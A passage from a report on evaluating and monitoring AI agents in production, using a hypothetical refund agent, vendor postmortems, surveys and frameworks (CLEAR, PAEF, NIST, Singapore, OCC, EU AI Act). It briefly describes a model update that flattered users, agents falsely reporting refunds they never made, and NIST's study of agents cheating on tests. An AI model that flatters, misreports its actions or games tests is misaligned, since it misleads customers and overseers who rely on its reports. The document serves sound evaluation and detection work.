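If something goes wrong, the shop needs a way to roll back to the old version. The model, instructions, tools and policy documents all affect the agent's decisions, so the shop should save them together as one numbered version. A rollback also helps staff find the cause, because a problem that continues afterwards probably comes from something else, such as a faulty tool. A rollback doesn't recover lost money, so staff also need a list of every decision the faulty version made. Rollbacks seem to be common. In a survey by Sinch, which sells customer messaging software, 74%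 of large enterprises had rolled back an AI agent, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*.

### Regressions that passed the tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of changes that passed tests but then made their products worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model behind ChatGPT. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers bugs in the servers that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026.

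| Change | Effect | Time from release to fix |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT model update, 24 April 2025 | The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulses | 5 days |
| Claude server routing, 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 30 days, longer on some cloud services |
| Claude server settings, 25 August 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers | 8 days |
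| Claude token selection, late August 2025 | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token | 9–18 days, depending on the model |
| Claude Code reasoning effort, 4 March 2026 | The model reasoned less by default | 34 days |
| Claude Code reasoning history, 26 March 2026 | The model kept losing its earlier reasoning | 15 days |
| Claude Code length limits, 16 April 2026 | The quality of its code fell | 4 days |

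In some of these cases, the company didn't measure the quality that got worse. OpenAI had tested its update on standard sets of questions, had experts try it, and had given it to a small group of users. The test results were generally good and the users liked the update, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honest advice. Some of the experts felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions.

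Those reactions were a poor guide because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had trained the update partly on such ratings, and it used the same kind to judge the trial. The shop would make a similar mistake if it judged a new version by customer satisfaction, since customers are usually happy to get a refund even when they weren't entitled to it.

Other faults appeared only in conditions that the tests didn't reproduce. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. The change that introduced the bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions, and finding the cause took more than a week. The bug was an ordinary programming mistake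 in the harness, but it made the agent forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

The length limits were instructions to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no regression. Anthropic later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss, since detecting a fall from 93% to 90% takes about 1,070 runs per version.

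The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Then a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic normally releases changes to a small group first and makes spot checks, but its evaluations didn't catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The share of requests understates how many people the bug affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and anyone who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it.

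Anthropic's tests did show slightly worse results with the change to reasoning effort. Anthropic accepted this in return for faster answers, but many users disagreed with the tradeoff. More testing wouldn't have settled whether it was worthwhile, since that depends on what users want.

User complaints led Anthropic to investigate in both years, and user feedback helped OpenAI recognise its problem over the first weekend. Users of a chatbot or coding agent read its output and can tell when it gets worse. The shop can't rely on such feedback, because a stranger who receives $60 may never report it.

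Both companies have since changed their procedures. OpenAI can now block a release because of a behaviour problem, even when the measurements look good. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. In 2026 it added a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, along with waiting periods and gradual release for changes that might reduce quality.

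### Reconciling claims with the ledger

Uptime, error rates and response times measure only technical success. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a system in which a service supplying user profiles began to time out. The system substituted old or default values in the correct format, and the eligibility rules treated them as complete. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but the logs showed no failures. The rise became visible only when somebody compared the service's slow periods with changes in the decisions. Pandey names no company and gives no error counts, so the case is hard to verify. Still, the shop could easily check for the same problem by plotting its daily refund rate beside the response time of its order search.

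A more direct check is to reconcile what the agent told customers with its payment calls and the ledger.

| Agent's message | Payment call | Ledger | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've refunded $60" | None | No refund | False success |
| "I've refunded $60" | Accepted | No refund | The payment failed later |
| "I can't refund this" | Accepted | $60 refund | The agent misinformed the customer |
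| "I've refunded $60 to your card" | Accepted | $60 to another customer's card | Wrong recipient |

Code has to compare individual entries, because errors can cancel out in the totals. Suppose the agent tells 212 customers in a day that it has refunded them, and the ledger contains 209 refunds. The totals differ by three, but an order-by-order comparison might find 208 matches, four reported refunds that are missing from the ledger, and one refund that the agent never reported.

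A judge model could extract the claims from the agent's messages, but it is simpler to have the harness write each confirmation from the ledger entry, so that customers get a confirmation only if the refund exists. The shop would then need a judge or a classifier mainly for claims that can't be checked against a record.

Reconciliation finds differences between records. If the agent wrongly refunds a kettle delivered 45 days ago and reports the refund accurately, the message, the call and the ledger all match, so reconciliation misses the error. A rule in code can catch that case, but a person has to judge whether the agent understood an unusual request.

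### Auditing a random sample

Staff can't read 10,000 conversations a month, but a random sample gives a limit on the error rate. If the agent is wrong in a share p of its decisions, the probability that n randomly chosen decisions contain no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if 300 audited decisions contain no error, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This limit is approximately 3/n.

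| Decisions audited without an error | Error rate is probably below | Errors still possible in 10,000 requests | Staff time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 hours |

So if an audit of 300 finds no errors, the agent could still be making almost 100 silent errors a month, which would cost the shop up to $15,000 at $150 each. If the auditors find one error among the 300, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

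The same formula gives the sample size needed to find a mistake. If the error rate is 0.5%, the shop has a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 1 − 0.995ⁿ = 0.95. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, or a sample of about 600.

These figures assume that auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only 80%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the error rate below about 1.2% instead of 1%. The sample also has to include refusals and escalations, where an error does not result in a payment.

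The shop can audit a larger share of hard requests than simple ones if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 1,000 of the monthly requests are hard and 9,000 are simple, and staff audit 150 of each.

| Requests | Audited | Errors found | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hard | 150 | 16 | 107 |
| 9,000 simple | 150 | 1 | 60 |
| All 10,000 | 300 | 17 | 167 |

The estimated error rate is 167 in 10,000, or 1.7%. Dividing 17 by 300 would give 5.7%, more than three times as much, because half of the audited requests were hard.

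Auditing only the cases that a judge model flags can't give an error rate. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 800 of 10,000 runs, and 323 of those were wrong, but it also passed 139 wrong runs that nobody would read. The larger danger comes after a change, when a new version may make a kind of mistake that the judge doesn't recognise. The number of flags may then fall while the agent gets worse, and the shop would mistake the drop for an improvement.

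Reading a modest sample of unflagged runs reduces the risk. With 139 errors among 9,200 unflagged runs, staff who read 200 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed, the judge rated its confidence in each response, and experts read the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

### Complaints, reversals and reruns

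Complaints are easy to collect, but small increases are hard to detect. If the shop normally gets 40 complaints a month, the number will vary by about six through chance, so ten extra complaints may not mean the agent has got worse. Anthropic had this problem in 2025 and 2026, when it could not at first distinguish reports of worse answers from ordinary variation in feedback. In 2025 it also had no clear way to connect the reports with particular changes. If the shop records which version handled each request, it can compare complaints per 1,000 requests between versions.

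When a member of staff reverses an agent's decision, that is better evidence of a mistake than a complaint, because the member of staff has examined the decision. But both reversals and complaints arrive late. One team in the interviews, which builds an agent for medical insurance, learns of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

The shop should also rerun its test suites after any change to the model, the instructions, a tool or the policy. If the policy has changed, the team should update the expected results first.

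Changing the model often causes trouble. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous 12 months, 47% of the respondents' companies had replaced the model in a live system while keeping the software around it. Of these, 55% found that the new model did as well or better. The other 45% had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model. For 70%, the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering. The chief technology officer of the software company Box says that engineers tailor their software to the model they started with, and then "a new model just maybe acts differently". Box now tests combinations of models and harnesses to find out which ones work.

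Some changes, such as a supplier's update, come without notice, so the shop also needs to rerun its tests on a schedule. Running the 40 regression cases every night would reveal a sudden collapse in performance within a day.

### How companies release and monitor agents

Surveys suggest that many companies still rely heavily on people to check their agents. Between July and October 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed developers of 86 agents in use or in pilots. Only 31 developers answered the question about how output was checked. Of these, 74% used people and 52% used judge models, often in combination. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 15 of which had no set of test cases with expected results and relied instead on trials with users, feedback and monitoring. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events, so the sample probably overrepresents teams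 close to research.

VentureBeat asked organisations that deploy autonomous agents how far they would let automatic evaluations replace human approval. In August, 56% either allowed some changes to live systems on automatic evaluation alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Only 32% already allowed this, and only for certain low-risk agents or changes. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

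The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 belonged to organisations with autonomous agents. The July survey had 108 respondents, according to Renascence, a consultancy. If a similar share of them had such agents, the true fall could be anywhere from about 6 to 32 points because of random variation alone. The surveys also covered different people, who had chosen to take part, and more of the August group made the final decisions on buying AI. Among those decision-makers the figure fell from 88% to 61%, so the change in the mix doesn't explain the whole drop. VentureBeat's respondents probably did become more cautious, but one month's difference between two small samples is weak evidence of a wider trend.

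In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release had seen at least one AI agent or feature pass the tests and then fail customers in the past year. The figure was about 50% in June, but that survey seems to have included organisations without such tests, so failures may not have become more common. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that 5% of the 157 enterprises in the June survey fully trusted automatic evaluation, and about a quarter checked quality on live requests in real time.

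Companies that sell monitoring or testing have published less flattering figures, which also help to sell their products. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Splunk, which makes monitoring software. In it, 56% said they couldn't measure the quality of their agents' output, while 58% said they could reliably catch invented answers. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% gave both answers, which are hard to reconcile.

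Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies using the agents. The deployments Lorica describes are cautious. At the American electric utility Duke Energy, agents run simulations for grid planning, and engineers make the decisions. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit reports, but people remain responsible for the final analysis.

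Two of the surveys also covered who is responsible for the quality of an agent's work. In Splunk's, 38% said their organisation hadn't decided who should deal with a misbehaving agent. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reports that 37% of enterprises with AI in live use had nobody formally accountable for its quality. The figure comes from a study of 101 American quality and technology leaders by the testing company QualiZeal and HFS Research. At the shop, the refund desk might see the complaints, the engineers the error rates and the accountants the ledger. One person needs to see all three and have the authority to switch the agent off.

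## What evaluation frameworks and official guidance require of businesses

A shop that writes its own release rule has to decide how much evidence is enough. Researchers, software sellers and governments have published frameworks that could help. Most cover more than technical success, but they don't specify how a company can show that its agent's decisions were right. The EU's AI Act is the only one of these official texts that is binding law, and its accuracy rules don't cover retail refunds.

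### The CLEAR framework

Most agent benchmarks report how often an agent completes a task, but not what each attempt cost or whether the agent followed company policy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes CLEAR, a framework named for the initials of its five dimensions.

| Dimension | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Cost | Success rate / dollars per task × 100, and total cost / number of successful tasks |
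| Latency | Share of tasks finished within an agreed time, such as 3 seconds for customer support |
| Efficacy | Share of tasks completed correctly |
| Assurance | 1 − policy violations / policy-critical actions |
| Reliability | Share of trials in which the agent succeeds k times in a row |

Mehta uses the name pass@k for the reliability measure that τ-bench calls pass^k. For critical uses, Mehta wants a score of at least 80% at k = 8. If every task were equally hard, an agent would have to succeed in about 97% of single runs to reach that.

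A weighted sum combines the five dimensions into one score:

CLEAR = w_C × C + w_L × L + w_E × E + w_A × A + w_R × R

The weights add up to 1, and each is 0.2 unless the company chooses otherwise. Mehta rescales cost and latency across the agents being compared. The cheapest agent gets 1 for cost and the most expensive gets 0, while the fastest gets 1 for latency and the slowest gets 0.

Mehta wrote 300 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each: 60 in customer support, 60 in software development, 50 in data analysis, 50 in process automation, 40 in legal compliance and 40 that involved several departments. Six agents did every task, including Reflexion, which reviews its own work and tries again; Plan-Execute, which writes a plan before acting; and Domain-Tuned, a smaller model with extra training for business tasks. To measure reliability, Mehta had the agents repeat 60 of the tasks ten times.

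| Agent | Success | Cost per task | Seconds per task | Policy adherence | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | 8.4 | 0.89 | 58.3% |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | 4.2 | 0.85 | 52.1% |
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | 12.7 | 0.91 | 61.2% |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | 6.8 | 0.88 | 64.5% |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 55.7% |
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 72.8% |

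No agent reached an 80% rate of succeeding eight times in a row. Reflexion had the highest success rate, 5.4 percentage points above ReAct-GPT-o3, but it cost 16.5 times as much. Even the best policy adherence score, 0.93, means about one violation in every 14 policy-critical actions.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. Domain-Tuned can't succeed eight times in a row more often than it succeeds once, unless the 60 repeated tasks were easier than the rest. Mehta describes its eight-run score of 72.8% as a drop of 10.8% from its single-run score, but that would make the single-run score about 82%, not 70.3%. Weighting the scores for the six kinds of task by the number of tasks gives averages of 73.4% for Domain-Tuned and 70.5% for ReAct-GPT4, which reverses their order in the table.

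Mehta's headline claims also need care. Mehta writes that the most accurate agents cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as efficient ones, but in the table Reflexion costs 4.1 to 19 times as much as the three agents Mehta considers efficient. The 4.4 to 10.8 range also appears in Mehta's summary of an earlier report by the software company Aisera. The fall from 60% to 25% over eight runs in Mehta's abstract comes from τ-bench.

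To check the framework, Mehta asked 15 people who lead AI deployments to each rate the results of 40 tasks for readiness to deploy, on a five-point scale. The success rate alone correlated at 0.41 with their ratings. Adding cost raised the correlation to 0.58, and using all five dimensions raised it to 0.83. Mehta concludes that CLEAR predicts "production success", but the study measured experts' opinions, not what happened when companies used the agents. It is reasonable evidence that people who deploy agents care about more than the success rate. These experts valued reliability most. CLEAR's list of measures is more useful to a company than its results.

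### Continuous evaluation

CLEAR applies to tests before release, so it can't detect a fault that starts later, such as the profile service substituting old values. In May 2026, Pandey proposed the Production Agentic Evaluation Framework (PAEF), which has five measures for evaluating live requests.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it might reveal at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade uncertainty | Average confidence of all steps − 0.5 × average confidence of the steps after the first doubtful one | The agent is unsure which order the customer means, but sure of everything after that |
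| Tool reliability | 1 − share of partial results × (1 + r) | The order search often leaves out the delivery date |
| Distribution health | Weighted average of how varied the outputs are and how rarely they repeat | The agent has almost stopped escalating |
| Explanation validity | Remove the stated reason and see whether the decision changes | The agent cites the delivery date but decides the same way without it |
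| Consistency between channels | Share of equivalent requests with the same decision × their similarity in meaning | The agent refunds by chat what it escalates by email |

In the tool formula, r is the correlation between slow tools and worse decisions, or zero if the correlation is negative.

Pandey illustrates cascade uncertainty with a five-step pipeline that ends in a risk decision. The first step identifies the customer with only 31% confidence, and the other four average 87.5%. The average over all five is 76.2%, which looks acceptable even though everything depends on a doubtful match. Pandey's formula gives a score of 0.762 − 0.5 × 0.875, or 0.325, but the published score is 0.462. All three published scores for pipelines with a doubtful step are exactly 0.3 below the average confidence, so the code probably subtracts a fixed penalty instead.

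The experiments use synthetic data and cover four of Pandey's seven types of failure. In one, the outputs narrow from 20 categories to 3 over five weeks while accuracy stays between 86% and 88%. Pandey chose those accuracy figures, so the experiment confirms only that the measure responds when outputs narrow. It can't establish how often outputs narrow in real systems while accuracy holds steady, or how many false alarms a company would get.

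PAEF would probably miss the leaking-kettle mistake. The search tool returned a complete order, so the call wouldn't count as partial, and the agent had no reason to doubt the result. None of PAEF's five measures compares the refund issued with the correct one. They can help the shop choose which conversations to read, but the shop would still need the ledger checks and random audits.

### How two sellers test agents

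Salesforce, which sells AI agents for sales and customer service, describes a three-part method in *Measuring Unpredictable AI*. AI models judge thousands of responses and give a reason for each verdict. Experts in the customer's business correct the agent. At one healthcare provider, these experts are billing specialists, and the agent can request their help during a patient's call. A simulator called CRMArena-Pro generates sales and service requests from synthetic data, including phone calls with bad connections and street noise.

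Salesforce also sorts failures by their consequences. A needlessly long answer is minor, an outdated price is worse, and revealing confidential information or making a promise beyond the agent's authority could endanger the business. The shop could similarly put a late reply, a wrong voucher and a disclosed address in different groups. Salesforce acknowledges that a judge model can be wrong and wants people to supervise it, but the article gives no error rates for its judges, so a buyer would have to ask for them.

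*From AI Agent Demo to Production* (Yu, 2026) describes the approach of another seller, Arklex AI, which tests agents with simulated users who have different personas and reruns the tests automatically as developers change the agent. Both companies rely heavily on simulation, which can produce far more conversations than staff could write. But the shop's simulated customers would have to make the same kinds of confusing requests as its real ones.

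### NIST and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guide covers language models and agents, and is mainly for technical staff, including those at companies that only deploy AI. Its practices, which NIST describes as preliminary and voluntary, cover choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST warns that automated benchmarks can't meet every aim of an evaluation.

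NIST's researchers also studied agents that cheat in tests. In a summary of the work, NIST suggests reading transcripts for signs of cheating, closing loopholes in the tasks and giving the agent clear rules. For the shop, this would include making sure the agent can't open the file containing the expected refund.

NIST has a project on "evaluation probes", which are automated tools inside an agent's workflow that look for faults in its outputs and record what they find in a machine-readable audit trail. This is the closest NIST comes to checking live decisions, and NIST describes the probes as still in development.

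Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. It is voluntary and applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them. As Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, these organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

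IMDA's advice on evidence is more specific than NIST's. According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, companies should test in many scenarios before release whether the agent completes the whole task, complies with policy, calls its tools properly and copes with changed conditions. They should then keep testing and monitoring it in use. A test of tool calls would catch the misnamed field in the kettle run only if it compared the field with the tool's documentation.

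IMDA also recommends human approval at important points and, as the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia notes, audits of whether those approvals work. If staff approve every refund the agent proposes, their approval is weak evidence that the refunds were right. When the framework launched, IMDA was also writing guidelines for testing agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI).

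### US bank regulators

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The new guidance covers testing a model, validating the ideas behind it and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly, although these methods would be a good basis for judging an agent's decisions. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is not enforceable and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

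A bank's AI agent is still subject to regulators' general expectations about risk management, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. Supervisors can criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. Following an executive order, it calls AI "super intelligence". It doesn't bind banks either, and they don't have to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026), but it lists what an examiner may ask about.

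The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm increases, even if the technology is simple. In the OCC's example, a rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By that reasoning, whether the shop's agent can issue refunds matters more than which model the shop rents.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank releasing an agent may first document its purpose, the data and systems it can use, the actions it can take and when a person should review or stop it. The bank may also monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

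State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella organisation published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and to perform consistently, and it requires developers to state each system's accuracy and how they measured it. Under Article 72, developers must also collect and analyse data on how a system performs after they sell it or put it into use. The Act has no separate category for agents, but these duties apply to any agent with a high-risk use.

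The accuracy duties don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start for many high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include the accuracy duties in Article 15. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in another chapter, but it should in practice start on the same dates because the delayed sections also define which systems are high-risk.

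High-risk uses include some in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that they also include judging whether a person is creditworthy. Paying retail refunds is not on the list. If the shop also let its agent judge which customers could afford to pay in instalments, the duties would probably apply to that part of the agent's work.

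A business is responsible for what its AI agent tells customers, even without a specific law on agents. Air Canada, for example, was held responsible when its chatbot misinformed a customer, Jake Moffatt.

### Comparing the frameworks

The table shows how each framework deals with six kinds of evidence.

| Framework | End state | Policy compliance | Repeated runs | Severity of error | Grader validation | Checks in live use |
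|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Success rate | Share of critical actions without a violation | Eight successes in a row | All violations count equally | None | None |
| PAEF | None | None | Same request through different channels | None | None | Continuous |
| Salesforce | Simulated requests | Judge models and experts | Many scenarios, not repeats | Minor, undesirable or dangerous | Human supervision, no error rates | Monitoring and escalation |
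| NIST | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on the benchmark | Left to the evaluator | Left to the evaluator | Transcript review for cheating | Probes in development |
| Singapore | Whole-task tests | Tested before release | Many scenarios | Human approval at important points | Audits of human approvals | Monitoring and testing |
| OCC examiner framework | Testing scaled to the stakes | Documented limits on actions | Validation adapted to varying output | Main basis for controls | Internal audit and independent challenge | Averages and rare harmful events |
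| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Stated accuracy | Legal duties, not company policy | Consistent performance | Depends on the use | Left to technical standards | Data collected throughout use |

The Act and the other official texts set no minimum success rate for an agent, understandably, since 98% might be good enough for vouchers and far too low for identity checks. Among the table's sources, only Mehta gives a numerical standard for an agent's reliability, 80% over eight runs, and Mehta doesn't derive it from the consequences of a mistake.

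Grader validation gets the least attention. Mehta and Pandey leave it out, and an audit of human approvals covers only part of it. A company could therefore follow most of this advice while using a judge model that misses 30% of wrong runs, and report too high a success rate.

### What the shop could show an auditor

If an auditor asked for evidence under the same six headings, the owner of the refund agent could present a good deal of evidence from the illustrative tests and checks in earlier sections.

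| Evidence | What the shop could show | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Ledger results for 40 regression cases, and a daily comparison of the agent's messages with the ledger | The correct outcome for most live requests |
| Policy compliance | The written policy, its later clarifications and 300 runs of critical cases without a forbidden action | Rules that nobody turned into a check |
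| Repeated runs | 15 runs of each of the 20 critical cases | Results for a wider range of critical cases |
| Severity of error | An average cost of $150 per silent error, and a separate limit on forbidden actions | A sound way to price a disclosed address |
| Grader validation | The judge's results on 300 labelled runs, with 70% of the wrong runs caught | A new calibration after each change to the agent, and the reviewers' own error rate |
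| Checks in live use | Audits of 300 random decisions a month, with the agent version for each | Errors that auditors don't recognise, and those rarer than the sample can reveal |

The shop should add a page, along the lines of the OCC's framework, on what the agent may do and who can stop it. The page takes an afternoon to write and helps an auditor judge whether the tests cover what the agent can actually do. If the agent can also change a customer's delivery address, 300 refund runs without errors don't test that ability.

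### Whether a single score helps a buyer

A buyer comparing a dozen agents on five measures will rarely find one that is best on all of them, so the buyer has to decide how much weight to give each measure. A composite score such as CLEAR at least puts the weights in writing, where colleagues can question them. In Mehta's study, the experts' ratings also followed the composite more closely than they followed the success rate.

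In a weighted score, good results on cost and speed can make up for policy violations. With equal weights, and with policy adherence as the assurance score, ToolFormer scores 0.70 and Reflexion 0.45 on Mehta's figures, although ToolFormer broke policy in 18% of policy-critical actions and Reflexion in 9%. For financial services, Mehta suggests a weight of 0.4 for reliability and 0.3 for assurance. If the other three dimensions get 0.1 each, ToolFormer still leads by 0.68 to 0.59.

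The score also depends on which other agents are compared, because Mehta rescales cost and latency between the best and worst agents. ReAct-GPT4 scores 0.63 among the six agents. If the buyer drops Reflexion from the list, ReAct-GPT4 becomes the slowest and most expensive, and its score falls to 0.44.

Rare errors barely change an agent's CLEAR score. Suppose the refund agent sends one customer's address to another customer in one of every 1,000 policy-critical actions. Its assurance score falls by 0.001 and its CLEAR score by 0.0002. Given the range of costs in Mehta's test, saving half a cent per task would offset that drop. Mehta writes that a single unauthorised disclosure can invalidate an otherwise perfect performance, but a disclosure doesn't have that effect in the formula.

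A plain success rate has the same weakness. Salesforce describes a "Success Rate Trap," in which a company celebrates 97% accuracy without asking what kinds of mistakes make up the other 3%. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately for a similar reason.

The buyer can avoid much of the problem by applying hard limits first, as in the shop's release rule, and using a weighted score only to rank the agents that pass. Expected monthly cost in dollars would be a better score for this than CLEAR, because it doesn't depend on the other agents in the comparison and anyone at the shop can dispute the dollar amount assigned to an error.

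The buyer should ask the seller which violations lowered each score and how many runs it is based on. A policy adherence score of 0.93 could mean that, in 100 critical actions, the agent left out seven disclaimers or sent seven refunds to the wrong people.
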